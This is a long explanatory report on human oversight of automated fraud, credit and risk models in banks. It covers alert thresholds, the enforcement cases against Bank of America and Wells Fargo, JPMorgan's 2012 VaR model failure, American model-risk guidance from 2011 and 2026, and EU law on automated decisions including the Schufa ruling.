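| Threshold | Alerts | Frauds flagged | Frauds missed | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 2,000 | 400 | 600 | 20% | 167 |
| High | 5,000 | 580 | 420 | 12% | 417 |
| Current | 10,000 | 700 | 300 | 7% | 833 |
| Low | 20,000 | 800 | 200 | 4% | 1,667 |

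Lowering the threshold would flag another 100 frauds, but only one in a hundred of the extra alerts would be right. If an analyst costs €40 an hour, the extra work comes to €33,000, or €333 per fraud. That is worthwhile if the average fraud costs the bank €500 and analysts recognise every fraud they see. If they recognise only half, each extra fraud they stop costs €667 and the bank loses money. (This leaves out the annoyance to 9,900 more genuine customers.)

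Suppose the desk has 20 analysts instead of 28. They can review 7,200 alerts a week, which leaves 2,800 unread. The unread alerts will contain about 196 frauds if the team takes alerts in the order they arrive, but only about 67 if it starts with the highest scores. A manager can often change the order without anyone's permission.

Reviewing alerts in order of score works nearly as well as raising the threshold if the bank lets unreviewed payments through. But if the bank holds payments until someone reviews them, more than 2,700 genuine customers are left waiting, and only a higher threshold will help them.

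Changing the threshold is therefore often the most useful thing a manager can do, since one change can affect more alerts than thousands of individual decisions. As in lending, however, someone else often controls it, such as a central fraud-strategy team. American supervisors expect this for money-laundering systems. Their examination manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, says that changes should generally need approval from the compliance officer or senior management, and that the bank should be able to explain its thresholds and should test them periodically. This restriction makes sense because a desk manager under pressure over the backlog could quickly clear it by raising the threshold.

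Senior managers can face the same temptation. U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its money-laundering software for at least five years, and did not have enough staff to review even those. In 2020 FinCEN, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency, fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000 after finding that he had not done enough in response to warnings. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, staff memos had described the team as "stretched dangerously thin", and the bank's regulator had warned several times against setting caps to suit the number of staff.

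Like many middle managers, LaFontaine's subordinates had found a fault in the system itself and reported it to someone with the power to act, but that did not get it fixed. The bank had paid its own penalty of $185 million in 2018.

The case also limits how far a manager can rely on the arithmetic above. A bank that misses a fraud mostly loses its own money or its customer's, and it can weigh that loss against the cost of analysts. But it has a legal duty to report suspected money laundering, even when it is short of staff.

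Missed frauds are also easier to count than missed money laundering. Most victims eventually notice that money has gone and call the bank, so the fraud manager gets a list of the 300 frauds that the model did not flag. Nobody reports missed laundering in this way, so someone has to investigate a sample of the activity just below the threshold to find it.

### Who gets blamed

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of €500 and thinks that each has a 2% chance of being fraudulent. If the analyst releases them all, the bank can expect to lose €1,000 on two frauds. If the analyst blocks them all, the bank can expect to lose €1,960, assuming that each of the 98 wrongly blocked customers costs it €20 in phone calls and lost goodwill. Releasing the payments is better for the bank and for those 98 customers.

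An analyst may be better off blocking every flagged payment. Each released fraud leaves a victim, a loss and a record of who approved the payment. A wrongly blocked customer proves their identity, gets the payment through and probably never learns the analyst's name, so the analyst has nothing to explain.

No study described here measured how often fear of blame leads analysts to block genuine payments, but British complaints show that banks also face uneven consequences. In the Kroo case, the ombudsman rejected the complaint, saying that banks may decide how much risk to take. The customer kept the £40 Kroo had paid as a goodwill gesture. In a 2025 case, the ombudsman Lawley found Santander at fault for not following up on a blocked account, but thought the £175 it had already paid was enough.

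Banks may be more likely to lose complaints about refusing to refund fraud victims than complaints about blocked payments, but there are too few individual decisions about blocked payments to compare the rates. The Paypers' *Monzo wrongly rejected refund complaints of fraud and scam victims* reports that the ombudsman service found against Monzo in 34% of 3,372 fraud and scam complaints, against NatWest in 33% of 1,972 and against HSBC in 32% of 2,535. A successful fraud complaint can cost a bank the whole stolen sum, so its managers have more reason to ask who released a payment than who blocked one.

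A customer who gets a block lifted may soon be blocked again. In June 2025 Lloyds stopped a payment of about £500 to a tradesperson. After a phone call, the bank restored the customer's access to his account, but two days later its system blocked him again when he tried to pay the same company. He could not pass the security checks by phone and had to visit a branch. There was some reason for concern, since the official company register listed the company as dissolved. The Financial Ombudsman Service rejected the complaint about the blocks and said it had no power to make Lloyds change its systems.

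Wrongly closed accounts are hard to count. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found that concerns about financial crime and long inactivity were by far the most common reasons British providers gave for refusing, suspending or closing accounts. But many firms found discrepancies in their own data on the reasons, according to Mondaq's *FCA update report on payment accounts and closures*. If a bank's records don't show why it closed accounts, a manager can't tell how often its suspicions were mistaken.

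If random file checks included blocked payments, blame for missing fraud and for blocking genuine payments would be more even, because an analyst who blocked 50 genuine payments to avoid one fraud would have to explain why.

### When a filter replaces the investigation

American regulators have punished banks for treating customers as fraudsters because of an automated flag. The largest dispute about human review involved Bank of America, which issued prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 states. When a cardholder reported a payment they had not made, investigators would check where it took place, look at cash-machine footage or contact the cardholder.

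Claims surged in the summer of 2020, and many were fraudulent. From September, the bank used a filter that automatically rejected any claim meeting at least one of three indicators. For most of the period, the bank also froze the account. According to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, the bank acknowledged in an internal presentation that individual accounts needed detailed review but called this "unmanageable" given the volume.

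The bank used the filter this way on claims from more than 100,000 people until June 2021. Some went months without their benefits. In California, the bank generally told people with frozen accounts to prove their identity to the state's employment agency. In August 2020, the agency answered and resolved 1% of its calls. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, lawyer, legal aid group or journalist.

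Whether review was unmanageable depends on how long each claim took. If each of the 100,000 claims needed half an hour, the bank would have needed 50,000 hours over about 36 weeks, or around 46 investigators reviewing claims for 30 hours a week. The task was harder than this estimate suggests, because claims came in surges and new investigators need training. Even so, a manager who had made the estimate could have asked executives for a specific number of people instead of telling them the work was impossible.

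Federal regulators fined Bank of America $225 million, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. The bank agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings.

Wells Fargo's system sent suspect accounts to employees for review, but customers still lost access to their money. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) says that from at least 2011 until October 2016, the bank typically froze all of a customer's accounts when it suspected that one deposit was fraudulent. The freezes locked out more than a million customers, for at least two weeks on average. Wells Fargo settled without admitting or denying the findings.

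The order requires Wells Fargo to use a lighter restraint, such as holding only the suspect deposit, where that is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. If a customer has €2,000 and pays in a doubtful cheque for €300, holding only the cheque lets them keep using the €2,000 that a full freeze would block. This makes each false alarm less harmful without changing the threshold. A fraud manager who can't get the model changed could still argue for a lighter block.

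### Do explanations help fraud analysts?

In two experiments at the same online shop, three analysts reviewed real past payments. The experiments are several years old but remain unusual because the analysts did this work for a living. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first showed the analysts only the payment data, then added the model's score, and finally an explanation listing the six facts that most influenced the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with more payments and more realistic conditions. The ranges cover different explanation methods.

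| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62% | 77% | 49% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 82% | 49% | 51 |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 |
| Data, score and meaningless explanation | Not tested | 81–83% | 30–39% | 56–62 |

In the 2021 experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, though that improvement could have been due to chance. In the 2022 experiment, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. Explanations built from random or irrelevant facts worked about as well as real ones.

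Half the payments in the earlier experiment were fraudulent, while the true share among reviewed payments was 15%. Analysts who expect 15% will release too many fraudulent payments when the share is 50%. Managers who test their own staff with planted cases may run into the same problem, because a test with far more fraud than usual may measure how well people adapt to the test.

Most of the time saved in 2022 probably came from fewer escalations. The researchers counted ten extra minutes for each payment passed to a senior analyst. With the score, escalations fell from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%, which would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment.

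Even with the score, the analysts caught only about half the frauds in front of them. Approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were. But the researchers estimated that missing a fraud costs the shop three times the payment's value, while wrongly refusing a customer costs 0.8 times. If all payments were of equal value, approving everything would therefore have cost about 13% of the possible revenue, compared with about 9% with the analysts. By the same estimates, the shop should refuse a payment once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%. A bank would need its own estimates, since it does not lose goods or sales in the same way.

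Explanations did raise analysts' confidence. They were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the data alone, 24% with the score and up to 36% with an explanation. Like the microloan evaluators who benefited from explanations, these analysts had many facts to test them against. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave the analysts little new information because the model was picking up the same signals they already used.

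The experiments had only three analysts, so one person's habits could affect the averages. All three went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The experiments also covered purchases from a shop, and a bank analyst reviewing transfers may have different information.

A newer system explains its alerts in short written reports. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month of live use by three full-time analysts looking for money mules, people who let criminals pass money through their accounts. The share of useful alerts rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. The team therefore had roughly 270 useful alerts a month, up from about 130. The analysts said the reports made cases easier to understand and included warning signs they did not usually monitor.

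The detection model produced the better alerts, however, and nobody tested whether the written reports improved the analysts' decisions. Analysts in the older experiment also felt better informed when they had explanations. The three analysts each had about five alerts per working day, which gave them far more time per case than analysts at a desk with thousands.

### What banks told the European Central Bank

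In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks about their use of AI. Ten used it for fraud detection. The banks reported lower fraud losses and fewer false alarms. All said that they kept people involved in fraud detection, but the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) shows that in some banks a person made the final decision, while in others a person reviewed decisions only afterwards, for example when a customer complained.

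Staff also generally made credit decisions with the AI's support, except on small retail loans, which some banks automated. In some cases "human in the loop" meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked, much as the German loan consultants do.

Few of the banks had explicit fallback procedures for when an AI system failed. If the system on a fraud desk fails on a Friday evening, the manager has to choose between letting payments through unchecked and holding thousands of them, so it helps to agree beforehand who can make that choice.

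All of this rests on what the banks said about themselves, and the ECB states that it is not a supervisory assessment. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, also warn against applying the findings to the whole sector. The workshops can show what banks count as human oversight, but not how often it corrects a mistake. (Most of the banks expected their fraud models to fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category.)

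Some banks let the experts who act on alerts send their conclusions back to improve the model. This gives a fraud team some influence over the model, but it can also pass on the team's mistakes. If an analyst blocks a genuine payment and the customer gives up, the bank may record the payment as fraud, and the next version of the model will be trained to stop similar ones.

AI may soon do more of the first sorting. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested language models on alerts about customers whose names resemble those on sanctions lists. In a pilot, one model wrongly dismissed about four of 112 true matches. A manager who checked only the alerts the model passed on to staff would never see those matches, so the study recommends drawing the sample for human review from the alerts the model dismissed.

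## JPMorgan's 2012 loss and the American rule of "effective challenge"

In early 2012, risk staff at JPMorgan Chase received hundreds of warnings about a trading portfolio that went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. In the same weeks, the bank adopted a new model that halved the reported risk. American supervisors had issued guidance nine months earlier on how banks should catch faulty models, and JPMorgan had much of what the guidance required in place, including a separate group that reviewed models before use.

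The model measured the risk of trading losses and was not used to make decisions about customers. But the case is unusually well documented, and it concerns challenges to a model rather than to its individual outputs. Several of the people who could have objected ran teams, so they resemble middle managers more closely than loan officers or claims doctors do. They also had an advantage over most managers in lending or claims, because questioning risk was their job.

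### What supervisors asked for in 2011

In *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis*, Brown, McGourty and Schuermann (2015) trace how American banks came to validate their models and argue that failures in managing model risk contributed to the crisis of 2008. Supervisors concentrated on validation until 2011, when they widened their guidance to cover how banks build, use and govern models.

The result was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies warned that a model can contain a fundamental error and that people can misuse a sound one. For example, a scorecard built on salaried borrowers may predict their defaults well but predict those of self-employed borrowers poorly.

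Their guiding principle was effective challenge, which they described as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model on time lacks the right incentive, even if they are skilled. A competent and independent validator has little influence if the model's owner can ignore the report.

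Validation means checking that a model works as intended. The checkers are generally people who neither built the model nor use it. They examine whether its design makes sense and still suits the bank's customers and markets. They also compare its forecasts with results, which supervisors call outcomes analysis. The agencies told banks to review each model at least once a year and to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired.

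Time is missing from the agencies' list of what challenge depends on, and JPMorgan's model reviewers were about to run short of it.

### A breached limit and a convenient new model

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that rivals nicknamed him the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which published its report in March 2013, found that the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. (This is the amount of debt the contracts referred to, after offsetting positions, rather than what the bank had paid for them.)

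The bank capped the office's value at risk, or VaR, at $95 million, which meant that the office should lose more than that on only about one trading day in twenty. In mid-January the office exceeded its cap and also took the whole bank over a separate limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit until the end of the month, by which time the office expected to have a new VaR model.

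For the same positions on 27 January, the office's VaR was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. With the new figure, the office was no longer in breach and could hold about 44% more of the same positions before reaching its $95 million cap. Under the old model, a portfolio of that size would have had a VaR of about $190 million, twice the cap.

The people involved had respectable reasons for changing the model. The bank's own management task force reported in January 2013 that they thought the old model overstated the risk and believed that new capital rules required a better one. A manager who thinks a credit score is too harsh on parents on leave might argue for a new score on similar grounds.

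The man who built the model reported to the trader who had asked for it, and the employee who ran the daily calculations reported to the builder, so neither could easily tell his superior that the new number was too low. The builder had also never developed a VaR model before, and he did not get all the support he asked for. These problems with incentives and skill arose before the validators saw the model.

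The validators, the Model Review Group, approved the model at the end of January. The task force found that the investment office had pressed them to finish, and it found some evidence that they sped up and became more willing to overlook operational flaws. The validators asked for only limited testing against past results.

The reviewers had noticed one of the flaws. The finance magazine CFO reports, from the task force's findings, that they called the bank's process of calculating VaR on spreadsheets "error prone" and "not easily scalable" but approved it anyway. The bank never automated the calculations, so employees went on copying data from one spreadsheet to another by hand.

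The reviewers had the authority to refuse and enough information to hesitate. They lacked time, and nobody made sure that the investment office fixed the problems they found. One remedy is to give conditional approvals an expiry date. For example, the bank could have required a return to the old model if the office had not automated the calculation by the end of March, until the work was done. This would have given the office a reason to finish, which it lacked while it could keep using the new model either way.

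### Dividing by the sum

The most famous mistake was in a formula. The spreadsheet had to work out how much certain market estimates had moved, such as the rate at which companies were expected to default. The builder intended to divide each change by the average of the old and new values:

relative change = (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

The spreadsheet instead divided by the sum of the two values, which is twice their average, so every change came out half as large as it should have. If a default rate rose from 2% to 2.2%, the correct relative change would be 0.2 ÷ 2.1, or about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would have given 0.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 4.8%.

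VaR depends on how much prices and rates tend to move, so an error that halves the measured movements makes a portfolio look much safer. The task force could not establish how much of the fall in VaR from $132 million to $66 million came from the error, or whether the error affected every instrument. Some of the fall came from deliberate changes in method. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes such mistakes as a common hazard, since users can mistype data or formulas and others can add errors as a file circulates.

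A reviewer could have become suspicious without finding the formula. The 2011 guidance recommended benchmarking, which means comparing a model with an alternative, and JPMorgan had an alternative in the model it was replacing. Someone could have asked the investment office to break down the $66 million difference by cause, such as better data or a different method. Any part that nobody could explain would have led the reviewer to the spreadsheet.

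Outcomes analysis could have caught the fault too. If a VaR figure is half what it should be and daily results follow the normal curve, losses will exceed the figure on about 20% of days instead of 5%. In a month of 20 trading days, that is about four days instead of one. A sound model would produce four or more such days in only about one month in sixty. Over three months, the reviewer would expect about twelve such days instead of three, a gap that chance is even less likely to explain.

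This test works only if the recorded losses are accurate. The Senate subcommittee found that the traders had been choosing favourable prices for their positions, and that by mid-March the gap between their values and ordinary market prices had reached $432 million. Losses left out of the records can't show that a forecast was too low. The test has a similar weakness in lending. If a team keeps extending repayment dates so that struggling borrowers don't count as defaulters, the scorecard will look better than it is, and a manager who compares defaults with predictions will find nothing wrong.

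### More than 330 breaches

The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and advisory levels between January and April 2012, or about four every working day. One problem can produce many breaches, since an office that stays over a limit for a month can breach it every day. But the breaches covered all five measures the bank used for this portfolio. Staff reported them routinely to traders, risk personnel and management, who mostly ignored them or raised the limit.

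The table shows four of the warnings and the condition for a successful challenge that seems to have failed in each case.

| Warning in 2012 | What followed | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| January: VaR goes over its limit | The bank raises the limit, then adopts the new model | Incentives: a lower figure solved the problem for everyone involved |
| From January: losses from a small rise in default risk exceed their limit, eventually by more than 1,000% | Staff report the breach and discuss replacing the limit | Authority: reporting it did not oblige anyone to sell |
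| Early March: a separate model shows a possible loss of $6.3 billion in a year | The office's head of market risk doubts the result | Skill: he judged the figure against the office's own analysis |
| 10 April: the VaR figure leaves out a $400 million loss | Staff correct that day's figure | Escalation: nobody asks whether the model has other faults |

The March warning is the most instructive for managers because it was dismissed by the head of market risk, Peter Weiland, rather than by a trader. He wrote that the numbers "look like garbage as far as I can tell", mainly because they were two to three times as high as before.

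The final loss was close to the $6.3 billion estimate partly by coincidence, because the estimate was for an extreme year, of the kind expected once in a thousand years, and was not a prediction for 2012. Weiland was right that a sudden jump in estimated risk can mean a faulty calculation, but he seems to have underrated the other explanation, that the risk had jumped because the portfolio had grown.

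Some invented probabilities show why he should have looked further. Suppose a manager thinks there is only a 20% chance that the risk has tripled. Suppose also that the model shows a tripling 90% of the time when the risk has tripled, and 10% of the time, because of a fault, when it has not. Once the model shows a tripling, the chance that it is real is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. Even a fairly sceptical manager should therefore treat the alarm as probably right, and checking it takes a few days' work.

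People in another part of the bank noticed the April error, and the staff concerned corrected it quickly. But they treated it as a one-off, so the formula that divided by the sum stayed in the model until the bank examined it properly in May. This was like overriding one severance case without asking why the form keeps producing the wrong result in such cases.

Iksil himself had told his superior in January that the size of the positions was becoming "scary". As the trader who held them, he was about as well informed as anyone could be, but the superior he warned was also responsible for the strategy, and the portfolio kept growing. Ina Drew, who ran the investment office, ordered the traders to stop on 23 March, after most of the positions were in place.

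The task force found that some risk staff in the office did not see themselves as fully independent or as free to ask hard questions and take concerns to the bank's central risk department. Their new chief risk officer gave them little help because, as CFO reports, he "was learning the role" while the traders were building the positions. An organisation chart would have shown a separate risk function with its own head, even though some of its members thought of themselves as the traders' colleagues.

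Outside supervisors did no better at first. According to the subcommittee, the OCC received notices of the breaches but did not investigate them, and it failed to question a new model that sharply cut the reported risk. So a risk manager who wanted the regulator's support in February could not have counted on it.

On 10 May the bank withdrew the new model and went back to the old one. It had told investors in April that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, a figure it restated as $129 million.

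### How much of the loss was the model's fault?

The new model probably made the loss larger, although nobody can say by how much. It did not choose the trades, and keeping the old model might not have stopped them. When the old model showed a breach in January, the bank first responded by raising the limit, and it could have done so again. The new model made another increase unnecessary and removed a warning that executives outside the investment office would have kept seeing.

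The sources also have different weaknesses. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force described its views on Dimon as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". A bank's own managers may find it easier to blame a spreadsheet and a few people in London than their chief executive. The Senate subcommittee had no such ties, though politicians investigating a bank have an interest in finding a scandal. The task force and the subcommittee agree on the facts that matter most here: the hurried approval, the manual spreadsheets and the warnings that nobody followed up.

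One bank in one year can't show how common such failures are. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that banks' trading losses exceeded their own reported VaR more often in the quarter after their equity capital fell. Banks appear to understate risk most when a high figure would hurt them most. They may not do so through spreadsheet errors, but their incentive resembles the one in the investment office.

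### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge. The people who perform it need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change.

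| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All that the agencies supervised, according to size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, even if the inputs are expert judgements | Complex quantitative methods, but not rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
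| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its importance |
| Who validates | Generally staff with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than where the validators sit |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the guidance |

The definition no longer includes incentives, though the agencies still mention them as a possible conflict of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. The omission seems odd after JPMorgan's loss. The model's builder was hampered less by a lack of formal independence than by working for someone who wanted a particular answer, and "independence" covers that problem only if a bank interprets the term broadly.

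The agencies also accept that an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model before anyone has finished validating it, and they advise limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. This is realistic, because a bank facing a new kind of fraud can't wait two months for a report before it updates its fraud model. But the investment office in January 2012 also thought its need was urgent, because the old model was showing too much risk. A manager who hears this argument could ask whether the hurry comes from customers and markets or from a limit that somebody is about to breach.

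The agencies present business managers' questions about unexpected results as a way to improve the model, but nobody is obliged to answer them.

The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time. Under that guidance, banks were to monitor how often and why staff overrode the score, and to track the performance of loans they approved below the cut-off. The 2026 guidance discusses adjustments to models and their outputs in general terms and does not specifically address tracking loan officers' overrides, though banks can still keep such records.

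None of this applies to insurers, which the states regulate. Cigna's claims reviewers could not have cited either version.

### Rules that no longer count as models

The exclusion of rule-based software matters because it may cover some harmful systems. Most people would still call a regression that produces a credit score a model, although a bank could argue that it isn't "complex", but the rule that turns the score into a refusal may not count as one. Bank of America's filter, which rejected unemployment-card fraud claims that met any one of three indicators, looks like the kind of fixed rule that is now excluded, and it was one of the most harmful systems described so far.

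Simple arithmetic in spreadsheets is also excluded. JPMorgan's VaR calculation would probably still be covered, because it applied statistical theory, and a model built in Excel is still a model. But a bank classifying its systems in a hurry might mistake it for simple arithmetic.

A manager who objects to a threshold or a filter therefore has a weaker claim under the guidance than one who objects to the score, even though managers can often see that a rule is wrong without any statistics. The agencies say that even a sound model can carry high risk if people misapply it, so a manager can describe a bad cut-off as a misuse of the score. Whether the validators accept that description is up to the bank.

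The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. They expect banks to apply their ordinary risk management to both. So if a language model that summarises loan applications for an officer keeps leaving out parent-company guarantees, a manager who notices must look elsewhere for a rule that obliges someone to check.

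### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026, when *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. Following a presidential order from the autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that American law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The name is misleading for readers who know the term from debates about machines more intelligent than people, because it also covers a chatbot that answers questions about overdrafts.

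The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and payments, and focuses mostly on generative and agentic systems. Its main principle is that control could increase with the harm a failure might do. A system with serious consequences may warrant less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

The OCC judges risk by a system's consequences rather than its sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents inside the bank. This is a better principle for managers than the one in the April guidance, which can exclude a rule because it is simple. By the OCC's reasoning, Bank of America's filter would deserve close attention because it determined whether people could access their benefits.

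Two of the framework's sixteen components bear directly on who can object. One covers humans "in the loop" and "on the loop", which usually means someone who watches a system and can step in but doesn't approve each decision. The other pairs independent challenge with internal audit.

The OCC lists human control both as a way to prevent unsafe actions and as a way to monitor a system and hold someone accountable for it. It lists independent challenge under assurance, meaning evidence that the controls keep working. This division is sensible because a reviewer who approves each payment can stop a bad one, but someone else has to check whether the reviewer ever does. The division also suggests that the OCC sees challenge as a task for auditors and other independent staff, so a lending manager who objects to a system would have to persuade one of them.

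Examiners have considerable freedom in how they apply this. The wording is full of "may" and "could", the examples are illustrative, and banks do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. An examiner who asks why nobody has overruled an AI system in six months could help a manager who has been asking the same question, but another examiner might never raise it.

### Relief, or less backing for people who object?

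The argument for the new guidance is that banks should review models in proportion to their importance. If a bank has 40 models and each review costs $20,000, reviewing them all every year costs $800,000. If it reviews the ten most important models every year and the other 30 every three years, it does 20 reviews a year for $400,000. It could also keep spending $800,000 and give each review twice as much time, which would have helped the reviewers at JPMorgan.

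Small banks gain the most, because a bank with one purchased scorecard and a few hundred loans a year learns little from a procedure designed for a trading floor. Its managers may also sit next to the person who can change the cut-off score. The agencies say their guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models.

The objection is that supervisors' expectations also gave people inside the bank an argument they could use. Warning that the bank's examiners will criticise a profitable model is a much stronger argument for delaying it than "I have doubts", particularly when the validator is junior. Under the 2026 guidance, failure to comply with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. That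 power is a real threat in cases of serious failure, but it does little for a manager whose complaint about a car-loan score has gone unanswered.

The legal change is smaller than it looks. The 2011 guidance was never law either, and rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already limited how far examiners could criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The new text makes this explicit on its second page, where executives will read it.

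JPMorgan's case can support either side. The bank had the 2011 guidance, a review group and a regulator with staff assigned to it, yet the faulty model was approved in a few weeks. So the older rule did not give objectors much protection when they needed it. On the other hand, the bank's validators were already giving way to pressure from the business, and it is hard to see how they would have stood firmer with less support.

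The second argument seems stronger for large banks. The new guidance keeps the idea that validators need standing but removes one source of it, so a bank that wants effective challenge now has to give its validators more of that standing itself. For a small bank with simple models, the looser guidance probably does more good than harm. There is no evidence yet on how banks have used their new freedom, since the guidance is less than eight months old.

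### Do validators' findings change models?

Banks rarely publish what happens after a validator finds a fault, but there is evidence on the broader risk function. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scores American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk management was, using facts such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

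We would expect this if a risk officer's standing matters. But cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and make safer loans. If so, promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would achieve less than the comparison suggests. The study also does not cover individual models.

Many of the internal models that the European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed estimate the risk that borrowers default, so they are closer to everyday lending than JPMorgan's VaR. By 2021 ECB inspectors had carried out 200 investigations at 65 large banks and made more than 5,000 findings. The banks had to correct the faults, and the corrections and related measures raised their risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they need, by about €275 billion, or 12%.

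Banks evidently change their models when the person who reports a fault can compel them to act. The same result reflects poorly on the banks' own validators, who had checked these models for years and had either missed thousands of faults or failed to get them fixed. The published totals do not show which. This matters because more training would help validators who miss faults, but not those whose reports the bank ignores.

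A bank can find out from its own records if it counts the right thing. Many banks track how many findings they have closed, but that number has the same defect as an override rate. The table shows two hypothetical banks that have each closed all 100 of their findings.

| How the bank closed the finding | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the model or restricted its use | 15 | 60 |
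| Added documentation | 65 | 25 |
| Accepted the risk | 20 | 15 |

Either bank may be right. If most findings were about missing paperwork, the first bank needed the 65 extra documents. Someone would have to read a sample and check whether the faults that cost money were among the 15. At JPMorgan, the reviewers' remark about error-prone spreadsheets would have belonged in such a register, which would have shown whether anyone had dealt with it by April.

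Credit Suisse, Cigna or a small savings bank could keep a register like this, and a team manager does not need to be a validator to add to it. Estimating the cost of delay helps. If a fault in a credit score lets through ten extra bad loans a month, each losing €5,000, a committee that takes nine months to answer has cost the bank €450,000. If the manager had written only that the score "seems too generous", the committee could have put the issue at the bottom of the agenda each time.

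## European and British law: when a human review counts

American supervisors address their guidance on models to banks, and customers can't rely on it. European and British law also gives customers rights, so a reviewer who accepts every score can cause legal trouble for the bank even if the scores are good.

These laws put duties on firms, on the people who oversee AI systems and, in Britain, on named senior managers. They contain little about the people who run credit or claims teams, so most conclusions about middle managers are inferences.

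### How a score became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the customer explicitly agrees. Customers can then at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

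The EU's top court (CJEU) made it harder for firms to avoid these rules by having an employee sign the refusal when it ruled on Schufa, the German credit bureau, in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from Schufa. She asked the bureau what it knew about her and wanted it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. Schufa told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

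The court applied three conditions. First, there must be a decision, which the judges interpreted broadly enough to include calculating a score. Second, the decision must be solely automated, as Schufa's scoring was. Third, it must affect the person significantly. For this last condition, the judges relied on a German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

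If a lender "draws strongly" on a credit bureau's score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The bureau makes that decision before anyone at the bank opens the file, and a later signature does not change how the bureau produced the score.

The judges worried about a gap in the customer's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not have demanded the scoring logic from Schufa, and the bank could not have supplied it because banks generally don't have it. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not a customer invokes it.

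### What this means for a reviewer who accepts the score

The ruling applies directly to the bureau and only indirectly to the bank's reviewer. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes it to mean that human involvement did not matter, because people almost always followed the score. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier go further and argue that a decision can count as automated even if the reviewer has real power to decide otherwise. That reading is plausible, because customers get no protection from a power that reviewers never use. But the court did not examine what the bank's employees were allowed to do.

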